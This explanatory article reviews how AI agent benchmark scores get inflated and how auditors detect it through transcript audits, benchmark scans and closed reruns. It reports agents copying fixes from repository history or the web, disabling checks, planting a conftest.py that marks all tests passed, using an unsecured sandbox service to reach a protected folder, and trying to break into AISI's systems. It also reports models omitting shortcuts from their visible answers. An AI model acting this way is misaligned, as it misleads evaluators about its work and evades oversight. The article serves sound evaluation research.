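# Shortcuts, memorized solutions or lenient grading: explaining inflated AI agent scores

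## Three causes of an inflated score

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or web search. Companies and outside evaluators compare agents on benchmarks, which are sets of practical tasks such as fixing bugs in real software or breaking into vulnerable servers. Software called a harness gives the agent the task, tools and a working environment, and collects its answer. A grader, which is a set of tests, a script or sometimes another model, then automatically checks whether the answer passes. The transcript records the agent's messages, tool calls and results during one run. The score is usually the share of tasks the agent passes.

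Readers can fairly take the share of tasks an agent passes as a measure of ability only if ability is the only way to pass, and often it isn't. An agent can find a shortcut during the task, it can reproduce a solution from its training data, or the grader can accept work that is wrong. All three raise the score, and the score alone doesn't show which of them raised it.

### How SWE-bench turns an old bug into a test

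Most of the evidence on this problem comes from coding benchmarks, and most of those are based on the design of *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built its 2,294 tasks from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site that hosts open-source software. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) and kept only those that the project had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's test files.

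Each pull request that survived supplies the four parts of a task:

- The text of the issue becomes the task description. It includes only comments that people wrote before the first commit of the fix, so that the discussion doesn't give the solution away.
- The code as it stood just before the fix becomes the agent's workspace.
- The original human-written fix becomes the gold patch, the task's reference solution.
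- The pull request's changes to the test files become the hidden tests.

Jimenez and colleagues then ran the tests before and after applying the gold patch. A test that fails before and passes after is a "fail-to-pass" test, which checks that the bug is fixed. A test that passes both times is a "pass-to-pass" test, which checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else. They threw out any task without at least one fail-to-pass test. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

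To score a patch, the harness takes a fresh copy of the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The agent gets credit only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and a missing test counts as a failure. The score doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at its patch. This hardly mattered in 2023, when the models in the original experiments had no tools. A retrieval program picked some files for them, they wrote a patch, and the best of them resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Today's agents have a command line and often an internet connection.

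The audits repeatedly discuss two successors to SWE-bench. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) assembled 1,865 longer tasks from 41 repositories and divided them into a public set, a private held-out set and a set of commercial code from startups.

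### One bug, four undeserved passes

In an invented task of the same kind, a calendar library has a function that adds months to a date. A user reports that adding one month to 31 January 2023 crashes the program, because there is no 31 February. The gold patch fixes this for every month and year by moving the day back to the last day of the target month. The hidden fail-to-pass test checks only that 31 January 2023 plus one month gives 28 February 2023. An agent earns the pass if it reads the issue, finds the faulty line and works out the rule.

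Suppose instead that the agent asks the package manager for the newest release of the library, opens the file, and copies the corrected function. This is solution lookup, which means finding the answer during the run. The agent may have had internet access for a good reason. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), once ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install the packages a task needed. An agent can also find the answer in the repository's own version history, or in a configuration file that somebody forgot to clean. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an analysis from the coding-tool company Cursor, notes that benchmarks built from bugs that were later fixed are especially exposed, because somebody has already solved every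 problem in them.

In another run, the agent doesn't look for the fix. It adds a line that returns 28 February whenever the starting date is 31 January and leaves the rest of the function alone, so adding a month to 31 March still crashes. The agent hasn't seen the hidden test, but the test checks the example given in the issue, which was easy to guess. This is grader gaming, which means producing something the grader accepts without doing the task. CAISI says the opportunity for this comes from the difference between what the evaluator wants ("fix the issue") and what the grader measures ("make the tests pass").

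Solution lookup and grader gaming are both forms of shortcut exploitation, which means earning credit during a run by a route the evaluators did not intend. Lookup produces a correct, copied function, while gaming produces a broken one. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) separate them by whether the agent's action changed the information the agent had about the answer or how the scorer treated an answer already fixed. They insist on this distinction because isolating the agent and reading transcripts works against lookup, while gaming calls for a better-designed grader.

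Now suppose the agent has no web access and a clean repository, and it writes the gold patch almost word for word, down to the name of a helper function that the issue never mentions. The library is open source, so its later versions and release notes were probably in the model's training data. Training contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in that data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving students the questions and answers before an exam, which helps them do better than other students even if they don't memorize everything. The effect varies in degree, from a patch the model can reproduce to a vague memory that the fix involved month lengths. Contamination refers only to what was in the training data, so a model may have seen the fix and still solve the bug by ordinary work.

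It is less obvious that credit for recall is undeserved, since a maintainer who remembers last year's release notes also fixes bugs faster, and nobody calls that cheating. Angulo and colleagues argue that prior access is a problem only relative to the ability the score is supposed to show. If the score is supposed to predict how an agent will do on bugs that nobody has fixed yet, remembering a fix is no evidence that it will do well on them.

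In the last version, the agent does its own work and gets it slightly wrong. It writes a table of month lengths that always gives February 28 days, so adding a month to 31 January 2024 returns 28 February instead of the 29th. The hidden test only checks dates in 2023, so the patch passes. This is lenient grading, in which a grader accepts wrong or incomplete work that the agent did not shape to fool it. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) traces one source of it to how the benchmark was built. The grader runs only the test files that the original pull request modified, so a patch can break behaviour that the project's other tests would have checked. A second source is tests that barely check the requested change, which OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* calls "low-coverage tests". Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Agent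 Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that if a grader gives credit to an empty submission, the score is misleading even when the agent has no strategy.

The boundary between lenient grading and grader gaming is hard to draw. The 31 January special case and the forgotten leap year are both wrong code that got past the same weak test. They differ in whether the agent was aiming at the test, and evaluators disagree about how much that matters. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, call every pass without a real solution "unearned", but they reserve the word "violation" for cases with evidence of a concrete way around the task, a knowing choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. CAISI's *Background* page on cheating sets the model's understanding aside, on the grounds that a measurement fails whenever a solution violates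 the evaluator's intent. An ambiguous special case could therefore count as cheating for CAISI and only as a grader weakness for Luo and colleagues. CAISI's position seems right for judging whether the score is valid, but the distinction that Luo and colleagues draw is useful for deciding what to repair and what to conclude about the model.

### Inflation, and the number nobody can observe

Inflation is the reported score minus the score the agent would get if only the intended ability could earn credit:

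*inflation = S(reported) − S(intended)*

Shao and colleagues use the same subtraction for individual shortcuts and call the result the "Mislead gap". Graders also reject correct fixes when the tests require a detail that the task never mentioned. These rejections lower both terms of the subtraction, so inflation as defined here covers only undeserved passes.

The number of undeserved passes can differ widely from the inflation, because an agent that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the work without it. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, and its transcripts show that it copied the fix in 20 of them. Luo and colleagues would report an "integrity gap" of 20 out of 70, or 29%, which is the share of passes that were unearned. But if the agent would have fixed 8 of those 20 bugs without the copy, S(intended) is 58 and the inflation is 12 points, not 20.

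The 58 in this example is a made-up value for S(intended), which nobody can observe in practice. To measure it, an evaluator would have to run the same agent on the same tasks with no answer within reach, no memory of the fix, and a grader that rejected every incorrect patch and otherwise agreed with the original grader. An outside evaluator can't delete one remembered bug fix from a trained model, and no test suite tries every input. Removing a source of inflation can also lower the score too far. Without web access, an agent can't find the published fix, but it also can't read the documentation that any working programmer would consult, so its score may drop below S(intended).

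Evaluators therefore use stand-ins. Shao and colleagues accept a paired rerun, an ablation that removes the shortcut, or a defensible baseline. When none of these exists, they report the shortcut without quantifying its effect. Even a good stand-in usually corrects for only one cause of inflation and leaves the others in the score. If the calendar task is rerun without web access, for example, a memorized fix still passes, and so does the patch that doesn't handle leap years.

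### What "contamination" means

The literature uses "contamination" for two of these causes. Deng and colleagues, and OpenAI in its 2026 post on SWE-bench Verified, use it in the older sense, to mean that a model saw the tasks or solutions in training. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, use "search-time contamination" for cases where an agent's web search turns up a page containing the test question and its answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) keeps that usage. Angulo and colleagues apply the word to both causes, with four types that reach the model through training and a fifth, "acquired" contamination, that the agent picks up during the run. So when a benchmark is described as contaminated, a reader has to check whether the model saw the material in training or the agent found it during the run.

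*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman on CAISI's research blog, sorts cheating into two kinds. In *solution contamination*, a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution. In *grader gaming*, a model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to score highly without fulfilling the spirit of the task. CAISI's longer write-up separates *training data contamination* from both, because an agent can look up an answer even when the benchmark is too new to have been in the model's training data.

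In the terms used above, solution contamination is solution lookup, training data contamination is training contamination, and grader gaming has the same name. Lenient grading has no counterpart in the scheme, because Hamin and Edelman define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it is built. An agent that simply forgets leap years isn't exploiting such a gap.

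### What each cause predicts

The three causes inflate scores in different ways, so changing the test affects each one differently. A closed rerun repeats the same tasks with a suspected shortcut, such as web access, removed. A replacement task should be similar in kind and difficulty, but its fix should not be in the training data or anywhere the agent can reach. Stricter grading checks the agent's original answer with more tests or a careful human reviewer.

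For the same reason, each remedy addresses only some of the causes. Deng and colleagues chose projects under copyleft licences for SWE-Bench Pro's public set because those licences create a legal barrier for companies that want to train on the code. A licence doesn't stop an agent from opening the project's public page during the run. Angulo and colleagues point out that private test sets keep the tasks out of training but don't prevent an agent from finding an answer in its working environment. Stricter grading would catch both the 31 January special case and the missing leap year, but an auditor would need the transcript to tell gaming from honest error. Stricter grading wouldn't catch a copied or remembered gold patch, since that patch is correct.

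The table gives the expected effect on the score when one cause acts alone.

| Cause | Web access closed | Task replaced by a new one | Same answer graded more strictly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solution lookup | Falls, if the answer came from the web; no change if it came from the repository's history or leftover files | Falls | No change, because the copied fix is correct |
| Grader gaming | No change | No change, if the new grader has a similar gap | Falls |
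| Training contamination | No change | Falls | No change, if the model recalls the fix accurately |
| Lenient grading | No change | No change, if the new tests are equally weak | Falls |

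## Searching the records of runs for shortcuts

Shortcut exploitation leaves more evidence than the other two causes of inflation, because the agent has to act to use the shortcut and the harness records its actions. In a transcript audit, people or language models search these records for passes the agent didn't earn. Auditors don't have to rerun the agent, so they can do this months later if someone kept the transcripts.

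To show that a shortcut inflated a score, an auditor has to establish that the agent could reach the shortcut, that it used it, and that using it earned credit. In the calendar task, an agent with web access can reach the published fix even if it never looks for a newer release of the library. If it opens the newer release but writes a different patch that fails the hidden test, it has used the shortcut and gained nothing. The shortcut raises the score only if the agent copies the function and the copy passes. An audit that checks only whether shortcuts were reachable will usually report a much higher number than one that also checks use and credit, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

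Language models do most of the reading, because the transcripts are too long for people. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* that a run can use 100 million to 1 billion tokens (word fragments) per task. Tools such as *Transect* (2026) use models to label what the agent was doing at each stage and link every label to the original lines, so a person can check it.

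### Scanning a benchmark before any agent runs

An auditor can check whether a shortcut is reachable by reading the benchmark's code, without a transcript. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a tool called BenchJack that has a coding agent do this in three stages. The coding agent first maps how the benchmark runs and grades a task, especially the points where the grader handles something the tested agent could have changed. It then searches the code for eight recurring kinds of flaw, such as answers stored where the tested agent can read them, or a grader that shares an environment with the tested agent. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point to see what score it gets. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model in a real evaluation.

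BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws in 10 popular benchmarks. Its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Only AgentBench, a mixed set of tasks, scored below 90%. On SWE-bench Verified, the exploit is a nine-line file named conftest.py. The harness restores the test files that the original pull request changed but leaves other files the agent created in place. Pytest, the program that runs the tests, automatically loads a conftest.py file in the project's main folder, and this one changes every test result to "passed".

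An agent could get a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified this way, but many agents never try, so published scores aren't necessarily fake. Some agents do use easier shortcuts. Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, which got about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers by copying gold patches from the repository's history.

The scan is more useful to the people who maintain a benchmark. Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent patch each benchmark, then ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but they cut the rate of new exploits by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues blame designs that let the agent's work run alongside the grader, which a patch to the code can't undo. On the four better-isolated benchmarks,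 three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%, and to zero on WebArena (web browsing) and OSWorld (desktop use).

### Separating a vulnerable task from a dishonest run

One task in Terminal-Bench 3 asks an agent to work out which messy billing records belong to the same customer. The correct answers were in the task's public repository. One agent used the records to build a matching program, while another downloaded the answers and rearranged them into the required format. Both got the same reward, and a scan of the task files would give the same warning for both runs.

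Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, use this pair to argue that an auditor needs evidence from the run itself. Their system scans the task files as BenchJack does, and it also records what happens in the evaluation software while the agent works: which protected files became visible, what the agent changed, what it handed to the grader and where the score came from. It then gives each run one of four verdicts:

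- *Checked*: the run passed all the checks that applied to it.
- *VectorExposed*: a shortcut existed, but there is no evidence that the agent took it.
- *AgentViolation*: the evidence shows that the agent tried or used a forbidden route.
- *Inconclusive*: evidence is missing or contradictory, so the system doesn't judge.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on 144 runs whose correct verdict they knew. BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 and got 121 right, or 96%. It did worst on the 50 honest runs on vulnerable tasks, labelling 37 correctly, wrongly flagging 3 as exploits and giving no verdict on 10. It labelled none of the 60 exploit runs honest. But the exploits were replays of known ones, and the agents in the honest runs on vulnerable tasks were guided toward the intended solution, so accuracy on subtler behaviour could be lower.

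An *AgentViolation* verdict still doesn't show that a score is inflated, because it also covers failed attempts. In one run, an agent couldn't write to the protected folder that held the graded output. It found that the service controlling its sandbox (the isolated environment it worked in) accepted commands without a password, and used that service to put its answer in the folder. The grader rejected the file and the reward was zero.

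That run also shows that a clean scan doesn't rule out a shortcut. The control service appears in none of the task's files, so a scanner reading those files could not have found it. Annotators had traced the exploit routes in hundreds of public transcripts, and Zheng and colleagues checked how many of the complete routes each scanner could find from the task files alone. BenchShield found between 77% and 100% depending on the benchmark, and BenchJack found between 23% and 94%. The comparison probably favours BenchShield, since its developers had to translate BenchJack's findings into BenchShield's categories.

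### Many attempts and few successes

In 2025, CAISI searched agent transcripts for cheating. Its tool gave three reviewer models the full transcript, the original score, the intended solution (such as the gold patch) and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. CAISI counted cheating as detected when the reviewers' average confidence was at least 5 out of 10. A separate flag marked cheating that led directly to a pass, and people then checked every such case.

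| Benchmark | Tasks | How the agent earned an undeserved pass | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | 40 | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Read a newer version of the code | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Wrote a patch that fits the tests but doesn't fix the issue | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | 15 | Caused the required effect without the intended vulnerability | Several tasks, by models including Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o |

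Cybench consists of challenges from past hacking competitions, in which the agent has to break into or analyse software to find a secret string called a flag. GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough published after the competition, searched it for text in the flag's format and submitted the result. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini had to fix a bug in which a check failed because some entries overlapped, but it disabled the check instead. CVE-Bench requires an attack that uses a particular known vulnerability, but GPT-4o brought one server down by sending it endless random data. Opus 4 looked at later commits in a repository's history, but none contained the fix it needed.

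The seven successes on SWE-bench Verified came from about 2,500 runs (five models with one run each on 498 tasks), so fewer than 0.3% of runs passed by a shortcut that CAISI could find. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the harness restores those files before grading. The model o3 also tried, without success, to plant a start-up file that would make the tests import a newer version of the library, an approach similar to BenchJack's conftest.py.

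Together with BenchJack's results, this suggests that the agents of 2025 often looked for shortcuts but were bad at finding ones that worked. The inference is tentative because CAISI searched logs it had collected for other purposes and warns that its tool may have missed cases. These results also don't show how often newer agents find shortcuts that work.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a more recent audit, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, in July 2026. A language model reviewed runs on hacking tasks and flagged any action that was out of scope or against the rules. Every model tested had tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more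 or less often. One task was impossible because of a configuration error, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

AISI's percentages count attempts, and its definition covers behaviour that may be unrelated to the score, such as attacking the wrong machine. AISI treats the percentages as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. They are weak evidence of inflation in AISI's published results, because its staff read transcripts by hand before publishing and, to the best of their knowledge, no model has achieved a reported result by cheating.

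### How HackDetect connects a shortcut to a score

HackDetect, the audit method that Shao and colleagues published in July 2026, tests for all three links. For each run it needs the benchmark's specification, the transcript, the submitted work and the grader's output. The specification matters because the same action can be innocent in one benchmark and a shortcut in another. Reading the repository's files is normal when fixing a bug, for example, unless one of the files is the gold patch. The audit then works in four steps:

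1. A filter goes through the transcript and picks out possible evidence, such as a read from a private folder. It casts a wide net and doesn't decide whether anything is wrong.
2. A language model acts as judge and takes one piece of evidence at a time. It can open saved files but can't run commands. It answers three questions: what could the agent reach that it wasn't meant to have; did the agent ignore it, come across it, deliberately use it or build something around it; and did the affected work get credit?
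3. HackDetect checks the judge's answer against the saved records. It throws out any citation of an event, file or line that doesn't exist. If the agent read a hidden file that had no influence on the submission, the finding is negative. It is also negative if the agent copied hidden answers and the grader gave no credit.
4. If there is a fair comparison score, HackDetect calculates the Mislead gap, *G = S(exploit) − S(intended)*, without the judge.

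Two runs on SWE-bench Pro show a complete chain. In one, the agent had to add an import feature to OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. The task's identifier contained the hash of the public commit it came from. The agent cloned the public repository, found the commit with the fix and checked out the finished files. In the other, on the automation tool Ansible, the fixed code and the hidden tests were already in the agent's environment. The agent ran the hidden tests, then compared its files with the fixed ones and confirmed that they were byte-for-byte identical.

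The audit also found a real run that got full marks for an empty submission. The task, from a set of long real-world tasks called WildClawBench, was to summarize a book chapter, but the agent read the chapter and stopped. The harness gave it full marks even though the benchmark's own validity check had marked the submission invalid. HackDetect records this as a misleading score with no use of a shortcut, which this reference calls lenient grading. The number of positive findings is therefore not the number of cheating agents.

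Shao and colleagues had a comparison score for only five cases, and the gap ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 is full marks. The gap of 1.00 came from the empty summary. Two other cases came from the developers of another benchmark, EdgeBench, and one was a test that Shao and colleagues constructed. The gap of 0.447 came from FrontierScience, OpenAI's benchmark of scientific research tasks, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the remaining runs averaged 0.403. Runs that never found the paper may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than repeating the same runs with the paper out of reach. Cursor and the security company Dreadnode have both done closed reruns of that sort. The five gaps show how much a working shortcut can add to a score, but they are far too few to give an average for the benchmarks.

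### What the HackDetect percentages count

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks, most of them from runs by Claude Opus 4.8. The share of positive findings ranges from zero to 67% across the benchmarks, but the denominators differ too much to rank the benchmarks by this share.

FrontierScience has the highest share of suspect passes, at 331 of 494 passing runs (about two thirds), mostly because the agent found the paper behind the question and transcribed its solution. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6 had similar rates (65.0% and 69.7%), which suggests that the problem comes from the benchmark rather than from a habit of one model.

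The share for AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks, is almost as high, at 24 of 36 tasks (66.7%), but Shao and colleagues counted every task where a shortcut was available, whether or not the agent took it. One task asks for a fast program that joins two tables, and the expected results were in a folder that the agent could read. Another asks for a fast sorting program and repeats the same input in every timed trial, so an agent could store the answer after the first one. The agent took neither shortcut and wrote a real program both times. The 66.7% is therefore closer to BenchJack's kind of result than to CAISI's.

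On SWE-bench Verified, 23 of 106 transcripts (21.7%) were positive, as were 14 of 130 (10.8%) on SWE-bench Pro. Shao and colleagues had selected these transcripts because they looked suspicious, and they did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, Terminal-Bench and WildClawBench. The share among all runs could therefore be far smaller, and these figures can't be used to correct a published score. Five sets totaling 820 transcripts had no positive findings.

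### How often the auditors are wrong

To check the judge, Shao and colleagues labelled 53 FrontierScience runs by hand. HackDetect flagged 29 of the 38 copied solutions (a recall of 0.76) and 2 of the 12 genuine ones, so 94% of the runs it flagged were copies (a precision of 0.94). The other three runs were answers from memory, which it doesn't try to detect.

HackDetect's precision of 0.94 is high partly because copying was so common in this sample that a tool that flagged every run would have reached 0.76. HackDetect wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine solutions, or 17%. If that rate held on a benchmark where only 5% of runs used a shortcut, it would correctly flag 38 of every 1,000 runs and wrongly flag about 158, and its precision would fall to 19%. The 820 transcripts without a single flag suggest that false alarms are much rarer elsewhere, and HackDetect also agreed with all 21 human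 labels on a set of machine-learning tasks. Still, the 0.94 can't be assumed to hold on a benchmark where shortcuts are rare. HackDetect also misses about a quarter of copied solutions, so its counts for this kind of shortcut are probably too low.

Other checks have been less accurate. Mohl and colleagues, who include researchers at AISI, scanned 1,081 transcripts for signs that the agent had access to the answer, and people reviewed 333 of them. With GPT-5.4 reading the transcripts, the scanner caught 70% of the violations and wrongly flagged 16% of the clean runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it caught 42% and wrongly flagged 5%. Because violations were rare, roughly six in ten of GPT-5.4's flags were wrong. The human reviewers could see the scanner's output while they graded, which may have biased their judgments toward its answers, so the real error rates could be higher.

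The scanners made some errors because they didn't account for what the task required. They flagged almost every run on CVE-Bench, because hacking tasks require looking for information that is supposed to be off limits. In another benchmark, a scanner treated missing software as a fault when installing it was part of the task. Zheng and colleagues gave a model only the task description, the transcript and the outcome of 40 runs, and it classified 36% of them correctly. It missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. This is worse than chance, which suggests that the sample had many honest runs that looked suspicious and many exploits that didn't, so the figure probably understates how well transcript reading works in general. HackDetect's judge, which also has the specification, the submitted work and the grader's output, did much better on its own sample. CAISI gave its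 reviewers the intended solution.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide with authors from AISI, CAISI and the evaluation organisation METR, recommends reading some transcripts before building a scanner, then validating the scanner's results. It also suggests looking closely at successful runs that took suspiciously few steps.

An audit that finds no violations is informative only if it covers enough runs. If a share *p* of runs contains a violation and the scanner catches a share *s* of those, the chance of finding none in *n* runs is (1 − *ps*)^*n*. With a 5% violation rate and a scanner that catches half, that chance falls just below 5% at 120 runs. Mohl and colleagues also give a figure of about 120, and about 75 for human readers who catch 80%. Finding no violations in 20 runs would be very weak evidence that violations are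 rare.

### What a transcript leaves out

The three FrontierScience answers that HackDetect left out of scope came from runs without tool calls, in which the model remembered the solution. An agent that copies a fix from the web has to download it, so the download appears in the transcript. An agent that remembers the fix goes straight to editing the file, as a skilled programmer might. HackDetect may not be entirely consistent about leaving out remembered solutions. One of its clearest positive findings comes from a task to search for the smallest sorting network for 16 inputs, meaning the fixed set of comparisons that sorts them in the fewest steps. The agent submitted the published 60-step solution without running the search. Shao and colleagues don't report that it looked the solution up, so it may have come from memory too.

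An agent sometimes reveals that it is using recalled knowledge, but an auditor can't count on this. In a CVE-Bench run that Mohl and colleagues examined, Opus 4.6 needed a secret key to forge a login. It wrote a comment that the key in this software "is known to be 'Dtale'" and used that key, although it appeared nowhere in the prompt or the tool output. Both scanners detected this, but neither they nor the human grader could determine whether it was a violation or a legitimate use of public knowledge. The human grade was 1 on a scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI likewise found GPT-5.2 reasoning from a library's release notes on a SWE-bench Verified task.

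Tests of visible reasoning suggest that a written record often won't reveal a memorized answer. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, compared models on maths questions from their training data and on fresh ones, while progressively limiting how much reasoning they could write. The accuracy gap between the two sets widened as the reasoning got shorter. With full reasoning the gap was small, because the models could work out the fresh questions too, and remembered answers came with derivations that looked like any others. So a sensible derivation isn't evidence that the model didn't already know the answer. The questions had short numerical answers and involved no tools, and nobody has shown that the same holds for a patch that an agent writes over many steps.

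Auditors may also lack access to the reasoning that would reveal a shortcut. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether models admit to using a hint that points to the answer. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its thinking traces and in none of its visible answers. For two other models, the figures were 97.8% against 3.0% and 97.8% against 5.3%. An auditor who sees only the visible answers would miss nearly all of these admissions. Companies often withhold the full thinking traces, and even AISI didn't have complete access for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Models may acknowledge shortcuts absorbed in training less often than these results suggest, because a hint in the prompt is easier to notice and mention.

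Even full access to the records doesn't settle whether a model used a remembered fix. AISI found that models often didn't mention a cheating action in their reasoning, though the transcript showed it. Opus 4.7 chooses when to write out its reasoning, and it rarely did so for the step in question. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half of the time. Since models often don't mention a shortcut that is visible in the log, their not mentioning a remembered fix is little evidence that they didn't use one.

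Some grader gaming is also hard to see without knowing how the grader works. In a test that Shao and colleagues built, an agent's program saved its results during an untimed warm-up. The timed phase used the same inputs, so the program only had to look up the saved answers, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. Saving results is usually good practice, so only someone who knew that the inputs repeated would recognise the trick. In a run that Zheng and colleagues describe, the agent had to write a program that marks maths answers. Its program inspected the software calling it to find the expected verdict. This happened only when the grader ran the program, after the agent's last recorded action, so an auditor had to read the submitted code to catch it.

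Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Stein and colleagues, which found that an auditor can detect some failures only by looking at many transcripts together. An audit that examines one run at a time, as HackDetect's does, can miss those failures.

Transcripts often don't help detect lenient grading. Mohl and colleagues point out that scanners can't find a flaw in the scoring function if nothing in the transcript reveals it. In the calendar task, the agent that fails to handle leap years reads the issue, edits the right function and submits, without touching the tests or the web. An auditor looking for shortcuts would record a clean solve. Somebody would have to check the patch itself to find the mistake.

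## Running the same tasks with shortcuts closed

A transcript can show that an agent copied a fix, but not whether it needed to. An agent that downloads the newest release of the calendar library might not know how to handle the last day of a month, or it might have been able to write the function itself but taken the quicker route. Rerunning the task with the shortcut removed can distinguish these cases, because an agent that still passes didn't need the shortcut.

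Inflation depends on need, while a transcript audit counts uses. A closed rerun measures the loss directly:

*share of passes lost = (S(open) − S(closed)) / S(open)*

S(open) is the score with the shortcut available and S(closed) is the score without it.

### Two leaks from 2025

Agents work on SWE-bench tasks in containers (packaged software environments) that include the project's version history, recorded by the tool git. SWE-bench's maintainers had written code to remove later commits, but it missed some, so some containers still included the commit that fixed the bug. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, trace the report of this leak to issue 465 on SWE-bench's GitHub page, from 2025, and note that SWE-Bench Pro later turned out to have the same problem. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later commits.

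The leak lasted longer in SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers languages other than Python, because the code that built some of its containers cleaned the history only for Python projects. Agents could take a pull request's number from the task description and search the history for it. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares eight models on the benchmark's 300 tasks before and after a cleanup of the history. None scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0.

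The other leak was on the web, where people had uploaded copies of three sets of difficult questions, with answers, to Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Han and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested three of Perplexity's search agents on these sets. The agents retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%.

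Han and colleagues also compared agents' results on the same GPQA questions with and without access to Hugging Face, and found that the leaked copies had helped one agent, Sonar Deep Research. A simpler comparison had missed this effect. It showed that the agents did no better on questions where they had found a leaked copy than on the rest, possibly because the two groups of questions differed in difficulty.

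### Cursor's strict harness

The best-known rerun of coding agents with shortcuts closed comes from Cursor, which sells a coding agent and trains its own model, Composer 2.5. Jain had a model read 731 transcripts of Opus 4.8 Max (Opus 4.8 run at its highest effort setting) on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditing model saw the task description and the full transcript but not whether the run had passed, so the outcome couldn't bias its judgment. It concluded that in 57% of the runs, Opus 4.8 had found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word, and that in 9%, it had found the fix in the repository's history. Among the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

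Some runs show how an agent comes to look for an existing fix. One task was based on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the container's copy of jq, but the container dated from after the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that the problem was already solved and looked for the solution. Another agent found a copy of the benchmark online with the hidden tests and the gold patch. A third got hold of the hidden tests and wrote the expected error message directly into its code.

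Jain then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness with two changes:

- *History*: the harness deletes the version history before the agent starts and replaces it with a single commit. It restores the original history only for scoring.
- *Network*: the harness blocks all connections except those to an approved list of package registries, which the agent may need in order to install software.

Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, or from about 637 passes to about 534 on 731 tasks. It lost about 16% of its original passes, although it had retrieved the fix in 63% of them. If it had needed the fix every time it retrieved one, it would have scored about 32%. If all the lost passes were among the roughly 400 that had retrieved the fix, it would still have passed about three quarters of those 400 without it. This is only an estimate, because Jain gives the totals and not the result of each task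 in both harnesses.

| Model and setting | Benchmark | Standard harness | Strict harness | Share of passes lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 16% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 28% |
| Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 10% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% | 4% |
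| Opus 4.6 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | under 1% |

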